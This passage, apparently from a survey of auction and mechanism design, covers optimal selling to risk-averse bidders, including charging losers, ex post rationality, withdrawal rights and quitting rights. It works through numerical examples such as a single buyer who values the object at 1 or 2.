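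Csóka and Viczián find payments that halve this to 0.050, the lowest possible if each person must be able to secure his average gain whatever the other does. Each person ends up with half the winner's value, plus a quarter of his own squared value, minus a quarter of the other's squared value. Some risk remains because the winner's value varies. The payments vary more because they act as insurance, and their variances add up to 0.139 instead of 0.089.

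A mechanism that cannot use money can insure participants only through the decision itself. In *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere*, Chen and Wang (2026) study a group choosing a direction when each member wants it to point as close as possible to a private ideal. Suppose three members' ideals lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other. If a lottery picks one member's ideal, each member has a one-third chance of perfect alignment, scored 1, and otherwise gets −1/2. A random direction perpendicular to the plane gives all three a certain 0, the same as the lottery's average. In four or more dimensions, Chen and Wang use this idea to build a rule that is truthful for every concave utility. Their proof again combines a certain payoff for honesty with Jensen's inequality.

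### What the insured mechanism cannot do

Dughmi and Peres acknowledge several limits. Under their rule, the seller pays the losers, which may be unnatural or impractical in an auction. The rule also does not work for auctions in which losers neither pay nor receive anything.

The seller must also be able to compute each bidder's average gain, G. Some randomised mechanisms draw an allocation from the right distribution without calculating that distribution, so the seller does not know G. The seller could estimate it by repeated draws, but the error may be large compared with a small true gain, and a concave utility can be very steep at small gains. An estimate always within a few per cent of the true gain would make honesty nearly optimal, but such an estimate is not always available.

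Keeping the allocation rule makes sense only if it is still a good rule when bidders are risk-averse. A designer who maximises the sum of the bidders' values has assumed risk neutrality, because payments cancel out of total welfare only when bidders are risk-neutral. For example, if a buyer with value 1 and square-root utility gets the object for free, her utility and the seller's revenue add up to 1. If she pays 0.75, they add up to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

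Kesselheim and Kodric (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents*, bound the welfare loss in a second-price auction with risk-averse bidders. They scale each bidder's utility so that it equals her value when she pays nothing and zero when she pays her full value. The highest possible welfare is then at most twice the largest sum of values, so the auction still achieves at least half of that welfare.

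The insured version can never earn more revenue than Myerson's optimum, because each bidder's average payment is the same as in some risk-neutral mechanism. With two uniform bidders and square-root utility, even a first-price auction without a reserve price earns more. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses no revenue, but show that mechanisms designed for risk-averse bidders can earn more by an unbounded factor.

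## The revenue-maximising auction when losers may be charged

The perfect-insurance auction earns no more than a seller could collect from risk-neutral bidders, and the first-price auction earns more. Maskin and Riley show that the seller can do better than both. Imposing risk on bidders who report a given value helps the seller only by deterring bidders with higher values from reporting it. In a first-price auction with two bidders, uniformly distributed values and square-root utility, a winner keeps a third of her value and a loser gets nothing. The bidders with the highest values therefore bear the most risk, although hardly anyone has a still higher value and needs deterring. The best auction instead puts the risk on bidders who report low values.

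### The seller's problem

By the revelation principle, the seller only has to choose three functions: the chance of winning Q, the payment after a win b and the payment after a loss a. With values between 0 and 1, she maximises her average revenue from each bidder,

∫₀¹ [Q(v)b(v) + (1 − Q(v))a(v)]·f(v) dv,

subject to three conditions. The first is the envelope condition, U′(v) = Q(v)·u′(v − b(v)). The second is interim individual rationality. Since U never falls as v rises, it is enough that U(0) ≥ 0. Nothing limits what the seller may take from a loser, as long as the bidder is willing to enter.

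The third condition reflects the fact that there is only one object. For every level y,

∫_y¹ Q(v)f(v) dv ≤ ∫_y¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv.

The left side is the probability that a particular bidder has a value above y and wins. The right side is (1 − F(y)ⁿ)/n, which is one bidder's share of the probability that at least one bidder has a value above y. With two uniform bidders and y = ½, the right side is 3/8. With a single buyer, the only limit that matters is that Q cannot exceed 1.

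The seller could charge each type a premium for insurance, but insuring a type raises the rents of all types above it. For each type, she has to weigh the premium against the increase in rents.

### One buyer worth 1 or 2

Suppose there is one buyer, who values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If she is risk neutral, the seller can earn at most 1 on average, whatever the probability Q of selling to the low type. The low type pays at most Q on average. The high type could take the same offer and gain Q, so the seller must leave her at least that much and can charge her at most 2 − Q. The average of Q and 2 − Q is 1.

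Now let u(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The high type gets the object for certain at a price p, because there is no higher type to deter from imitating her. The low type wins with probability Q and pays b after a win and a after a loss. The seller leaves her an expected utility of zero, which means

Q·e^(b−1) + (1 − Q)·e^a = 1.

The high type must do as well by paying p as by taking the low type's offer. The seller raises p until the two are equal:

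e^(p−2) = Q·e^(b−2) + (1 − Q)·e^a.

Let x = Q·e^(b−1), the first term of the participation equation. Then (1 − Q)·e^a = 1 − x, and the second equation becomes e^(p−2) = x/e + 1 − x. The low type's offer therefore affects the high type's price only through x.

If Q rises slightly while x stays fixed, b has to fall and a can rise, and these changes exactly offset each other in the low type's average payment. The remaining effect is that the seller collects b slightly more often and a slightly less often. She gains from this if b exceeds a and loses if b is less than a, so at the best Q the two are equal and the low type pays a flat fee t, win or lose.

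With b = a = t, the definitions of x and 1 − x give

e^t = 1 + (e − 1)x and e^p = e·[e − (e − 1)x].

Revenue is (t + p)/2, which is largest when the product of e^t and e^p is largest. The expressions 1 + (e − 1)x and e − (e − 1)x always add up to 1 + e, so their product is greatest when each equals (1 + e)/2. This happens at x = ½. The remaining numbers follow:

- The fee is t = ln((1 + e)/2) = 0.620.
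- The high type's price is p = 1 + t = 1.620.
- The low type's chance solves ½ = Q·e^(t−1), so Q = e/(1 + e) = 0.731.
- Revenue is (0.620 + 1.620)/2 = 1.120.

The low type would not want the high type's offer, since she would pay 1.620 for an object worth 1 to her.

The seller gives up 0.111 on the low type, who pays 0.620 for a lottery worth 0.731 on average. In exchange, she can leave a risk-averse high type a rent of 0.380, where a risk-neutral one would require 0.731, because imitating the low type carries a 27% chance of paying 0.620 for nothing. This gains her 0.351 on the high type, and averaging the gain and the loss over the two types gives the extra 0.120.

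The menu depends on the seller judging the buyer's risk aversion correctly. If the buyer were risk-neutral, she would take the lottery whatever her value, and revenue would fall to 0.620.

The same steps work for u(x) = 1 − e^(−rx), where r is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

| r | Low type's chance of the object | Low type's fee | High type's price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 |
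| 1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 1.620 | 1.120 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.717 | 1.717 | 1.217 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 1.863 | 1.363 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.931 | 1.931 | 1.431 |

As r grows, revenue approaches 1.5, the buyer's average value, and the seller almost always delivers the object. At r = 5, a 0.7% chance of paying 0.863 without receiving the object is enough to make the high type pay 1.863.

### How much risk each type bears

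The condition that determines the risk in the general problem comes from a small change to one type's payments. Suppose the seller cuts type v's payment after a win by one cent and raises her payment after a loss by just enough to keep her expected utility the same. The seller's expected revenue from this type then falls by 1 − u′(v − b)/u′(−a) of a cent per unit of winning probability.

The change also makes the rent grow more slowly at v, so every higher type ends up with less expected utility. A unit of expected utility taken from type x is worth 1/u′(−a(x)) to the seller, because she can collect it as a larger payment after a loss. At the optimum, the loss and the gain are equal:

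f(v)·[1 − u′(v − b)/u′(−a)] = −u″(v − b)·∫ᵥ¹ f(x)/u′(−a(x)) dx.

If u is linear, both sides are zero for any payments, so with risk-neutral bidders it does not matter how payments are split between winning and losing. If u is strictly concave, the right side is positive for every type below the highest. A winner then has a lower marginal utility than a loser of the same type, so she is strictly better off winning. At the highest type, the integral is zero because there are no higher types to deter, and she gets full insurance.

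Maskin and Riley point out that the theory of optimal income taxation has the same structure. In that theory, everyone except the most able person should face a positive marginal tax rate.

### Two buyers worth 1 or 2

Kumru and Yektas (2008), in *Optimal Multi-Object Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, solve the two-value problem for two or more buyers with exponential utility. If the seller serves low-value buyers, the object goes to the buyer with the highest value. High-value buyers are fully insured, and the seller pays them when they lose. Low-value buyers pay the seller whether they win or lose, but they pay less when they lose.

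Take two buyers like the one above, with r = 1. A high type beats a low type and wins half the time against another high type, so her chance is ¾. A low type can win only against another low type, so her chance is ¼. Solving the two-value version of the risk condition with these chances gives:

| Value | Chance of winning | Payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
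| 1 | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.895 | −0.105 | 1.395 |

Revenue is 1.617. The seller could earn at most 1.5 from two risk-neutral buyers, for example in a second-price auction with a reserve price of 2.

With one buyer, the seller withheld the object from the low type 27% of the time, but with two she never withholds it, because raising the low type's chance is still worthwhile. The marginal value to her of raising that chance is b − a, which falls to zero at Q = 0.731 with one buyer. With two buyers, the difference is still 0.418 at the highest chance the low type can have without taking the object from a high type. Taking it from a high type, whose difference is 2, would lower revenue.

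### Properties of the best auction

Maskin and Riley prove that, when values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, bidders with higher values v have a higher chance Q of winning and pay a higher price b when they win. As v rises, fewer types remain above it, so the seller needs to impose less risk at v and can raise b toward full insurance. Bidders accept a higher price only with a better chance of winning, so Q rises as well. Over any range of values where the feasibility condition binds, Q rises because the highest bidder wins.

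Bidders with the lowest values among those served pay a penalty when they lose. The lowest type who can win has an expected utility of zero, and those just above her have only slightly more. Since each of them is better off winning than losing, she must pay when she loses. The penalty rises with v at first but eventually turns into a subsidy. The highest type has a positive rent and full insurance, so she must gain even when she loses.

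If absolute risk aversion is constant or decreasing, a bidder never pays less when she wins than when she loses. For a single buyer with constant absolute risk aversion, the two payments are equal wherever Q is strictly between 0 and 1, as in the one-buyer example.

A bidder with a higher value also pays more on average. If the average payment fell over some range of values, the seller could offer every type in that range the lowest type's contract. She would collect at least as much from them, and because that contract has the lowest Q and b in the range, rents would grow more slowly. Every type above the range would then have less rent, so the seller could charge them more after a loss.

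The seller also refuses to serve bidders with the lowest values if absolute risk aversion is constant or decreasing. Suppose instead that every type above zero had some chance of winning. Since winning is better than losing, v − b would be at least −a for each of them, so b could exceed a by at most v. But b is never below a, so the two would be equal at v = 0. A bidder who places no value on the object would then be equally well off winning or losing. This is full insurance, which the risk condition allows only for the highest type. Serving a bidder who barely values the object also brings in almost nothing and adds to the rent of everyone above her. If only a few values are possible, the lowest may be well above zero, and the seller may then serve everyone, as she does with two buyers who each value the object at 1 or 2.

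A seller can charge losers by setting a non-refundable entry fee. Kumru and Yektas note that in some cases the best auction is a modified first-price auction in which low bidders who lose forfeit their entry fee.

### One buyer with many possible values

With one buyer, a buyer with a high enough value gets the object for certain, so full insurance no longer describes the highest type's outcome. If absolute risk aversion does not rise with wealth, the lowest types get nothing, the middle types get a lottery and the highest types get the object. For a risk-neutral buyer, a single price is optimal, so Q is always 0 or 1.

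For a value uniform on [0, 1] and u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the problem has an explicit solution. A middle type pays the same fee t whether or not she gets the object, and the risk condition makes the fee rise with her value at the rate

t′(v) = (e^v + 1)/(e^v − 1),

which is about 4 near v = ½. Buyers below 0.443, the solution of e^v + v = 2, stay out. Those above 0.567, the solution of v·e^v = 1, buy the object for 0.505. Between these values, the fee rises from 0 to 0.505 and the chance of getting the object rises from 0 to 1. A buyer with value 0.505, for example, pays 0.27 for a 62% chance.

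Revenue is 0.2513, compared with 0.25 from a single price of ½, the best single price whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. The lotteries add only half a per cent, against 12% in the two-value example. In that example, a risk-neutral seller is indifferent about serving the low type, who makes up half the population, so withholding the object from her does not reduce expected revenue. With uniform values, this is true only of buyers whose values are close to ½.

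Maskin and Riley also interpret Q as the item's quality, meaning the probability that it does not fall apart. The seller then offers middle types a flawed product even though a perfect one would cost her no more.

### Assumptions about utility and the distribution

These results need the marginal utility u′ to be convex, which holds whenever absolute risk aversion is constant or decreasing. They also need the condition on the density of values that makes the local incentive constraint sufficient. That condition generally depends on the payments after a loss, which are part of the solution, so one has to solve the problem before checking the condition.

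Convexity of u′ also explains why the best auction uses fixed payments. Suppose type v's price after a win were random, and the seller replaced it with its average. The bidder would be better off, because u is concave. Her average marginal utility after a win would fall, because u′ is convex, so the rents of higher types would grow more slowly. The seller could then raise payments after a loss and earn more from this type and from those above.

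Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2011), in *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion*, give another reason for constant absolute risk aversion. As in the comparison of first-price and second-price auctions, replacing payments that depend on rivals' bids with fixed ones keeps each bidder's expected utility the same, and she pays more on average for the certainty.

The argument for fixed payments holds only if risk aversion does not rise too quickly with the bidder's value. Maskin and Riley's example, where the price is randomly 0 or 3, violates this condition because the buyer who values the object at 1 is risk neutral and the buyer who values it at 2 is risk averse.

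The results also assume independent values. With correlated values, a seller can often collect the entire surplus from risk-neutral bidders, but Maskin and Riley left open which auction is best when bidders are risk averse. Kumru and Yektas report Esö's later finding that the seller can collect the entire surplus from risk-averse bidders only if the correlation is strong enough.

### Matthews's analysis of constant absolute risk aversion

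Steven Matthews studied nearly the same problem in *Selling to Risk Averse Buyers with Unobservable Tastes* (1983), which appeared a year before Maskin and Riley's paper. He assumed constant absolute risk aversion and a utility of v − b after a win. Under these assumptions, he proved that the highest type gets full insurance when there are several buyers, and he showed by example that this can fail with only one buyer.

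Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Possibly-Final Offers*, summarise his best mechanism as one in which a buyer who pays more up front has a greater chance of getting the object. In the example with one buyer who values the object at 1 or 2, paying 0.620 up front gives a 73% chance of getting it and paying 1.620 guarantees it.

Under his narrower assumption, Matthews derived conditions for an optimal auction that are both necessary and sufficient. Maskin and Riley's first-order conditions are only necessary, because their incentive constraint is not convex.

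Exponential utility removes this difficulty. If we describe a contract by Q, Q·e^b and (1 − Q)·e^a, a bidder's expected utility from any report is linear in the last two, so every incentive constraint is linear. The seller's revenue is concave in the three numbers. A contract that satisfies the first-order conditions is therefore optimal, so the solutions of the two-value examples above are optimal.

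### Several objects and unequal bidders

Risk aversion also changes the best way to sell two objects, for the same reason. Selling them separately can be optimal when buyers are risk-neutral. Kumru and Yektas study risk-averse buyers who each have a high or a low value for each object, and assume that a buyer who values one highly is likely to value the other highly too. When all buyers have low values for both objects, the best auction gives both to the same buyer. Losing both objects is worse than losing one, so bundling makes a low report riskier and therefore less attractive to buyers with high values.

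Bhalgat and colleagues extend Maskin and Riley's problem to several identical units and to bidders whose values come from different distributions. They compute the best auction by linear programming, using a generalised feasibility condition, and the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

The resulting auction is truthful only on average over the rivals' values. The paper therefore also constructs one in which truthful reporting maximises a bidder's expected utility whatever the others report. It earns at least 63% of the maximum revenue with one unit for sale and at least 87% with ten, and the share approaches 100% as the number of units grows. The seller must still know each bidder's utility function.

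### A seller who is also risk averse

If the seller is risk averse, most of Maskin and Riley's results hold almost unchanged with one buyer, but their method fails with two or more. A risk-neutral seller can add up her average revenue from each bidder, so the function Q is all she needs to know about who wins. A risk-averse seller cares about the distribution of her total revenue, which depends on how the bidders' payments vary together.

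Siedner (2020), in *Optimal Selling With Risk-Averse Agents*, works out the one-buyer case. His buyer gets a fixed amount of utility from the object and has a separate, concave utility for money. Maskin and Riley found that risk over money does not help to screen buyers with this form of utility, and Siedner's buyer indeed pays the same whether or not she gets the object. Her chance of getting it still varies continuously with her type, so the seller offers infinitely many lotteries.

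To see why, suppose first that only the seller is risk averse and that she sets a single price z. A buyer whose value is just below z pays nothing, and one whose value is just above z pays z, so for values near z the seller has a roughly even chance of receiving 0 or z. She can instead offer these buyers a half chance of the object for a sure payment of slightly less than z/2. This lowers her average revenue a little but removes that risk, and she prefers it for values close enough to z.

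A risk-averse buyer leads to the same problem. Siedner measures payments by how much they reduce the buyer's utility. Each further unit of lost utility brings in less money than the last, so even a risk-neutral seller's gain is concave in the buyer's lost utility. If buyer and seller both have utility 1 − e^(−αx) for an amount x of money, a payment that lowers the buyer's utility by s gives the seller utility s/(1 + s).

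Siedner measures a buyer's type by the utility they get from the object, and proves that the buyers who get it for certain are exactly those who would buy it at the best single price if everyone were risk neutral. This result does not hold for the utility u(v − b). In the uniform example above, the cut-off for certain delivery is 0.567, whereas a risk-neutral seller facing a risk-neutral buyer would sell to any type above 0.5.

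He also finds that a single price guarantees the seller a share of the maximum utility that depends only on the distribution of the buyer's type. With constant absolute risk aversion, this share reaches up to 99.5%. The uniform example also gives 99.5%, although its utility function is different. The case for running lotteries is therefore weak when there is one buyer and the distribution is smooth.

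Bhalgat and colleagues give an approximation to the optimal auction for several risk-averse bidders and a risk-averse seller. With one object, their mechanism guarantees the seller about a quarter of the highest utility she could get from any auction in which she never pays a bidder and no truthful bidder ends with a loss. They also note that fixed payments may no longer be best, since random payments give a risk-averse seller more ways to smooth her total revenue.

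### Practical objections

Miller and colleagues object that the optimal mechanisms in Matthews and in Maskin and Riley charge buyers who do not get the object, while in ordinary bargaining no money changes hands if the parties fail to agree. They also doubt that buyers would understand the incentive constraints well enough for such schemes to work.

Lotteries raise a further problem, which Miller and colleagues discuss for random contracts in general. A buyer who sees one outcome cannot tell whether the seller used the promised probability. In the two-value example with one buyer, she would pay 0.620, sometimes receive nothing, and be unable to check that her chance was really 73%. The problem is smaller with several bidders, because whether a bidder wins depends on her rivals' reports instead of a draw by the seller. But losers still owe a penalty, and a bidder who agreed to it may refuse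 to pay once she has lost.

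## Requiring that no bidder ends up with a loss

The auction that earns the most from risk-averse bidders penalises bidders who report low values and lose. Such penalties are hard to collect, and the law bars or limits some similar charges. A seller can instead promise that no truthful bidder will end up with a loss. This promise lowers her revenue when bidders are risk averse, but not when they are risk neutral.

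### Three participation requirements

Interim rationality requires only that a bidder's expected utility U(v) be at least zero, so she may lose money in some outcomes. Ex post rationality rules out such losses for a truthful bidder, who pays at most v when she wins and nothing when she loses, though the seller may pay her for losing. A ban on loser payments is stricter because the loser's payment a(v) must be exactly zero, while the winner still pays at most v.

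The all-pay auction is interim rational but not ex post rational. The perfect-insurance auction is ex post rational but violates the ban on payments to losers. The second-price auction satisfies all three requirements.

Authors often use one name for the last two requirements. For example, *Robust Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Sellers* (Sundararajan and Yan, 2010) defines ex post individual rationality as never charging a bidder more than her bid and charging her only when she wins. The paper also rules out negative payments, so its definition is equivalent to the ban.

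### Why the promise is free with risk-neutral bidders

Suppose a truthful auction for risk-neutral bidders leaves the lowest type a gain of zero. Type v wins with probability Q(v) and pays p(v) on average. The seller can instead charge p(v)/Q(v) to a winner and nothing to a loser. Every report then leads to the same chance of winning and the same average payment, so truthful reporting is still optimal. Since the bidder's average gain vQ(v) − p(v) is at least zero, the new price is at most v. The revised auction therefore earns the same revenue without leaving any bidder with a loss, and it even satisfies the ban on loser payments.

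In the all-pay auction with two uniform bidders, for example, a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.32 whether or not she wins. Under the revised rules she pays 0.40 only when she wins, which happens with probability 0.8. If the distribution is regular, the seller doesn't need this conversion, because a second-price auction with the right reserve price already prevents losses and earns Myerson's maximum.

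Converting losing fees into a higher price for winning changes a risk-averse bidder's incentives. By the envelope condition, rents then rise faster with type.

### The two-value example without losing fees

In the earlier example, a single buyer with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The low type gets the object with probability Q, and pays b if she gets it and a if she does not. Raising either payment brings in more money from the low type and makes her offer less attractive to the high type. The seller therefore raises both as far as ex post rationality allows, to b = 1 and a = 0, which leaves the low type with zero whether or not she gets the object.

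A high type who took this offer would gain 1 with probability Q and otherwise nothing. The seller sells her the object for certain at a price p that leaves her equally well off:

1 − e^(p−2) = Q·(1 − 1/e).

Solving for p gives revenue of

(Q + p)/2 = ½·[Q + 2 + ln(1 − Q(1 − 1/e))].

The derivative is zero when 1 − Q(1 − 1/e) = 1 − 1/e. The solution is:

- The low type gets the object with probability Q = 1/(e − 1) = 0.582.
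- The high type pays p = 2 + ln(1 − 1/e) = 1.541.
- Revenue is (0.582 + 1.541)/2 = 1.062.

The seller earned 1.120 with losing fees, and she could earn at most 1 from a risk-neutral buyer. Requiring ex post rationality therefore costs her about half of her gain from the buyer's risk aversion.

The seller earns less because the low type's offer is less risky for a high type. With the flat fee of 0.620, a high type who took that offer would gain 1.380 or lose 0.620. Without the fee, she would gain 1 or nothing. The seller partly compensates by withholding the object from the low type 42% of the time instead of 27%, but still has to leave the high type a rent of 0.459 instead of 0.380.

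In the interim optimum, only the low type's contract can cause a loss, since the high type always gets the object and keeps 0.380. In Maskin and Riley's general solution, too, a winner never ends with a loss, because she is at least as well off as a loser of the same type and her expected utility is not negative. Only the fees that low types pay when they lose can cause a loss. Removing these fees also changes what high types pay, because it makes the low types' contracts more attractive to high types.

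### Two buyers, and a buyer with many possible values

With one buyer, ex post rationality and the ban on loser payments lead to the same solution, because the high type never loses. With two buyers of this kind, the chances of winning are ¾ and ¼ as before, and the seller would like to insure the high type against losing. Ex post rationality allows this, but the ban does not. The best contracts are:

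| Requirement | Low type pays if she wins | Low type pays if she loses | High type pays if she wins | High type pays if she loses | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rationality | 0.535 | 0.117 | 1.895 | −0.105 | 1.617 |
| Ex post rationality | 1 | 0 | 1.828 | −0.172 | 1.578 |
| Ban on loser payments | 1 | 0 | 1.763 | 0 | 1.573 |

The seller could earn at most 1.5 from two risk-neutral buyers under any of the three requirements. In this example, most of the lost revenue comes from not charging losers, and very little from not paying them.

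With a single buyer whose value is uniform on [0, 1], the seller earned 0.2513 by charging losing fees and offering some buyers lotteries. Without losing fees, the best she can do with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) is to post a price of ½ and earn 0.25. A buyer just above the lowest type served would gain very little by taking that type's offer. The buyer's utility is nearly linear over such small gains, so making the offer a lottery does little to deter her from taking it. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−rx), lotteries that never leave the buyer with a loss beat the posted price only when r exceeds 4.

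### Very risk-averse buyers

For u(x) = 1 − e^(−rx), the same steps as in the two-value example give

Q = 1/(1 − e^(−r)) − 1/r.

The results for one buyer are:

| r | Low type's chance, ex post | High type's price, ex post | Revenue, ex post | Revenue, interim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 1.541 | 1.062 | 1.120 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 1.581 | 1.119 | 1.217 |
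| 5 | 0.807 | 1.677 | 1.242 | 1.363 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.770 | 1.335 | 1.431 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.954 | 1.472 | 1.493 |

The cost of ex post rationality first grows with risk aversion and then shrinks, because revenue approaches 1.5, the buyer's average value, with or without losing fees. For large r, revenue falls short of 1.5 by about (ln 2)/r with losing fees and by about (1 + ln r)/(2r) without them. At r = 100, the shortfall is about four times as large without fees, though it is small in both cases.

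The two requirements converge because a very risk-averse bidder refuses almost any chance of a loss. With this utility function, her expected utility is at least zero only if the average of e^(−rX) is at most 1, where X is her net gain. A loss of L or more makes e^(−rX) at least e^(rL), so its probability can be at most e^(−rL). For a loss of 0.5 or more, that bound is 61% at r = 1 and 0.7% at r = 10. As r grows without bound, interim rationality rules out every loss that has a fixed positive probability.

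The seller who charges no fees also gets close to the full surplus, because a high type risks losing her gain if she pretends to be a low type. At r = 10, the low type's offer gives her a gain of 1 with 90% probability. She would rather pay 1.770 and keep 0.230 for certain than accept a 10% chance of getting nothing.

### Entry fees and all-pay rules

A non-refundable entry fee charges losers more simply than the optimal auction does. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1] and utility u(x) = 1 − e^(−x). A first-price auction with the best reserve price, just below ½, earns 0.420. Replacing the reserve with an entry fee of about 0.18 keeps out bidders with values below about 0.45 and raises revenue to 0.424. The gain is under 1%, partly because every entrant pays the same fee, whatever her value.

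An all-pay auction charges losers, but it charges the most to those with the highest values, whom the optimal auction insures. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) solves for the all-pay equilibrium numerically for two bidders with uniformly distributed values. Risk-averse bidders with low values bid less than risk-neutral ones, those with high values bid more, and revenue rises. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a bidder with value 0.4 bids 0.075 instead of 0.080, and one with value 0.8 bids 0.331 instead of 0.320. Revenue is 0.347, compared with 0.333 from a second-price auction and 0.354 from a first-price auction, where losers pay nothing.

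If bidders differ in risk aversion, an all-pay rule may also discourage some of them from bidding. Kesselheim and Kodric construct an all-pay auction with three bidders in which the third is far more risk averse than the others. He always bids zero because every positive bid gives him negative expected utility. A low bid loses too often, and a higher one still risks losing to a rival with a very high value.

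Charging losers deters risk-averse bidders from making low reports, but with risk-loving bidders it lets the seller sell them a gamble. *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents* (2018) finds that the best auction for risk-loving bidders gives the winner the object for free and charges the loser a random price, provided that the seller can set prices far above a measure of how much the bidders like risk.

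Whether charging up front helps also depends on how the buyer is assumed to make choices under risk. In *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer*, Chawla, Goldner and colleagues (2018) study a buyer whose utility is linear in money but who treats a chance x of a gain as if it were a smaller chance y(x). They find that an up-front charge for a lottery generally earns less than a charge collected only when the buyer gets the object.

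Suppose that the buyer values the object at 1 or 2 and treats a probability of ½ as ¼. The low type would pay at most 0.25 up front for a half chance of the object. If she pays only when she gets the object, she accepts a price of 1, which brings in 0.5 on average. A high type would value either offer at 0.25, so charging up front lowers the seller's revenue without making the low type's offer less attractive to the high type.

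### Why sellers accept the rule

Charging losers has benefits besides screening. *Revenue Variance Minimization* (2024) calls the assumption that losers pay nothing inappropriate in many real situations. If losers may pay, the seller can spread her income over more outcomes. When bidders draw their values from the same distribution, she can collect a constant revenue, as in Esö and Futo's auction, without ever paying a bidder.

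Even so, sellers often cannot collect such payments. In procurement, where the bidders are suppliers, a winner whose costs turn out too high may go bankrupt. Krähmer and Strausz (2014), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, point out that limited liability and bankruptcy law then restrict how much the buyer can recover. Buyers therefore collect a performance bond in advance and return it once the work is finished. Suppliers who are short of cash and cannot borrow freely can post only a limited bond.

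The law also limits what contracts can demand. Krähmer and Strausz cite American and German rules that let courts strike down or reduce disproportionate contract penalties, and a California law that bars employers from demanding cash bonds from employees or applicants. These rules don't specifically address losing bidders, but a penalty for not getting an object resembles the charges they restrict.

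A seller who relies on an unenforceable fee may earn much less than one who never planned to charge it. In the two-value example with one buyer, suppose the buyer can refuse to pay the 0.620 if she does not get the object. A high type then gets an expected utility of 0.547 from the low type's offer and 0.316 from her own, so she claims to have the low value. The seller collects 0.620 with probability 0.731 from either type, and revenue falls from 1.120 to 0.453. Giving up the fee in advance would have earned the seller 1.062.

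### When bidders can walk away

Ex post rationality protects only bidders who report truthfully. A legal right to walk away also protects those who lie, so it changes the incentive constraints as well as the participation constraints. If a bidder can refuse any outcome that leaves her with a loss, type v gets

Q(z)·max{u(v − b(z)), 0} + (1 − Q(z))·max{u(−a(z)), 0}

from reporting z. Truthful reporting must be at least as good as this for every z.

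If losers neither pay nor receive anything and each report leads to a fixed price after a win, the right to walk away makes no difference. A bidder whose false report leads to a price above her value can now walk away with zero instead of taking a loss, but truthful reporting already gives her at least zero. If the false report leads to a price below her value, she would not walk away.

Payments to losers create a problem when winners can walk away. In the ex post rational auction for two buyers above, a high type receives 0.172 when she loses. Without a right to walk away, a low type has no reason to imitate a high type, because the low type would probably win and have to pay 1.828 for an object worth 1. With that right, she can refuse the object if she wins and collect 0.172 if she loses, so she lies. The perfect-insurance auction has the same weakness. With two uniform bidders, someone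 who has no use for the object can report 2/3, walk away after winning, and receive 0.22 after losing. In either case, the seller can remove the incentive to lie by paying losers nothing.

Compte and Jehiel developed the theory of quitting rights for bargaining. In *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, they note that people can refuse to sign a contract and can often also leave after signing it. Most labour contracts, for example, let employees resign, while employers have less freedom to replace them.

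In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel (2009) study parties who divide a sum of known size. Each party has a private alternative to agreement and can veto the result, and nobody may receive a subsidy. Some inefficiency is then inevitable, no matter how the parties' alternatives are correlated. The bets that Myerson's seller uses to exploit correlated values would fail here, because bidders with a veto would refuse to pay after losing a bet.

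*On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality* (Galavotti, Muto and Oyama, 2008) shows how an ex post rational mechanism can fail when participants can quit. Two risk-neutral partners own equal shares of a business, and the one who reports the higher value buys the other's half. The price depends on both reports and always lies between them, so a truthful partner never regrets taking part.

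Suppose values are private and uniform on [0, 1], and a partner with value 0.3 reports 0.5. If she is the seller, her higher report raises the price she receives. If she is the buyer, the price is above 0.3, so she quits and keeps her half. On average she gets 0.221, compared with 0.212 from telling the truth. Without the right to quit, she would get less on average by lying than by telling the truth.

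The European Union gives consumers a right of this kind when they buy online or by mail order. They can withdraw within two weeks, and the seller must refund all payments. Krähmer and Strausz study this right with a risk-neutral buyer who learns her exact value only after signing the contract. Because of this delay, forbidding losses lowers the seller's profit even without risk aversion.

Suppose the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value, which he learns only after the sale, is drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Without a right to withdraw, the seller can charge ½ up front and hand over the good. She earns ½, the buyer's average value, and a buyer whose value turns out to be 0.2 loses 0.3. With the right to withdraw, any buyer with a value below the price returns the good, so the seller's best price is ½ and she earns ¼ on average.

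Krähmer and Strausz then let the buyer have some private information when she signs, such as whether her value is likely to be high. Without withdrawal rights, the seller offers several contracts, each combining an up-front fee with a price the buyer pays later if she wants the good. More optimistic buyers choose higher fees and lower later prices. With withdrawal rights, the seller cannot keep any fee, and Krähmer and Strausz prove that she does best to offer everyone the same price. A buyer who prefers a contract with a higher later price must gain at least as much from it as from the one with the lowest price above cost. If the seller drops the higher-priced contract, the buyer switches to one that leads to more trade and leaves her no more rent.

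The result still holds if the seller may keep a small non-refundable bond. In the uniform example, a buyer who faces a price of ½ expects to gain 1/8, so she would accept a bond up to that amount. With a large enough bond, the right to withdraw no longer matters and the seller again offers several contracts.

Krähmer and Strausz find that mandatory withdrawal rights have ambiguous effects on welfare. In the uniform example, the buyer gains 1/8 on average, but total surplus falls from ½ to 3/8 because buyers with low values return a good that costs nothing to supply. In other cases, the seller responds with a price that excludes so many buyers that consumers as a group are worse off than without the right.

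## A solvable case: bidders whose utility stops rising at a cap

For most concave utility functions, the incentive constraints are nonlinear and the best auction is hard to derive. Fu and colleagues solve the problem for one simple family,

u(x) = min(x, C).

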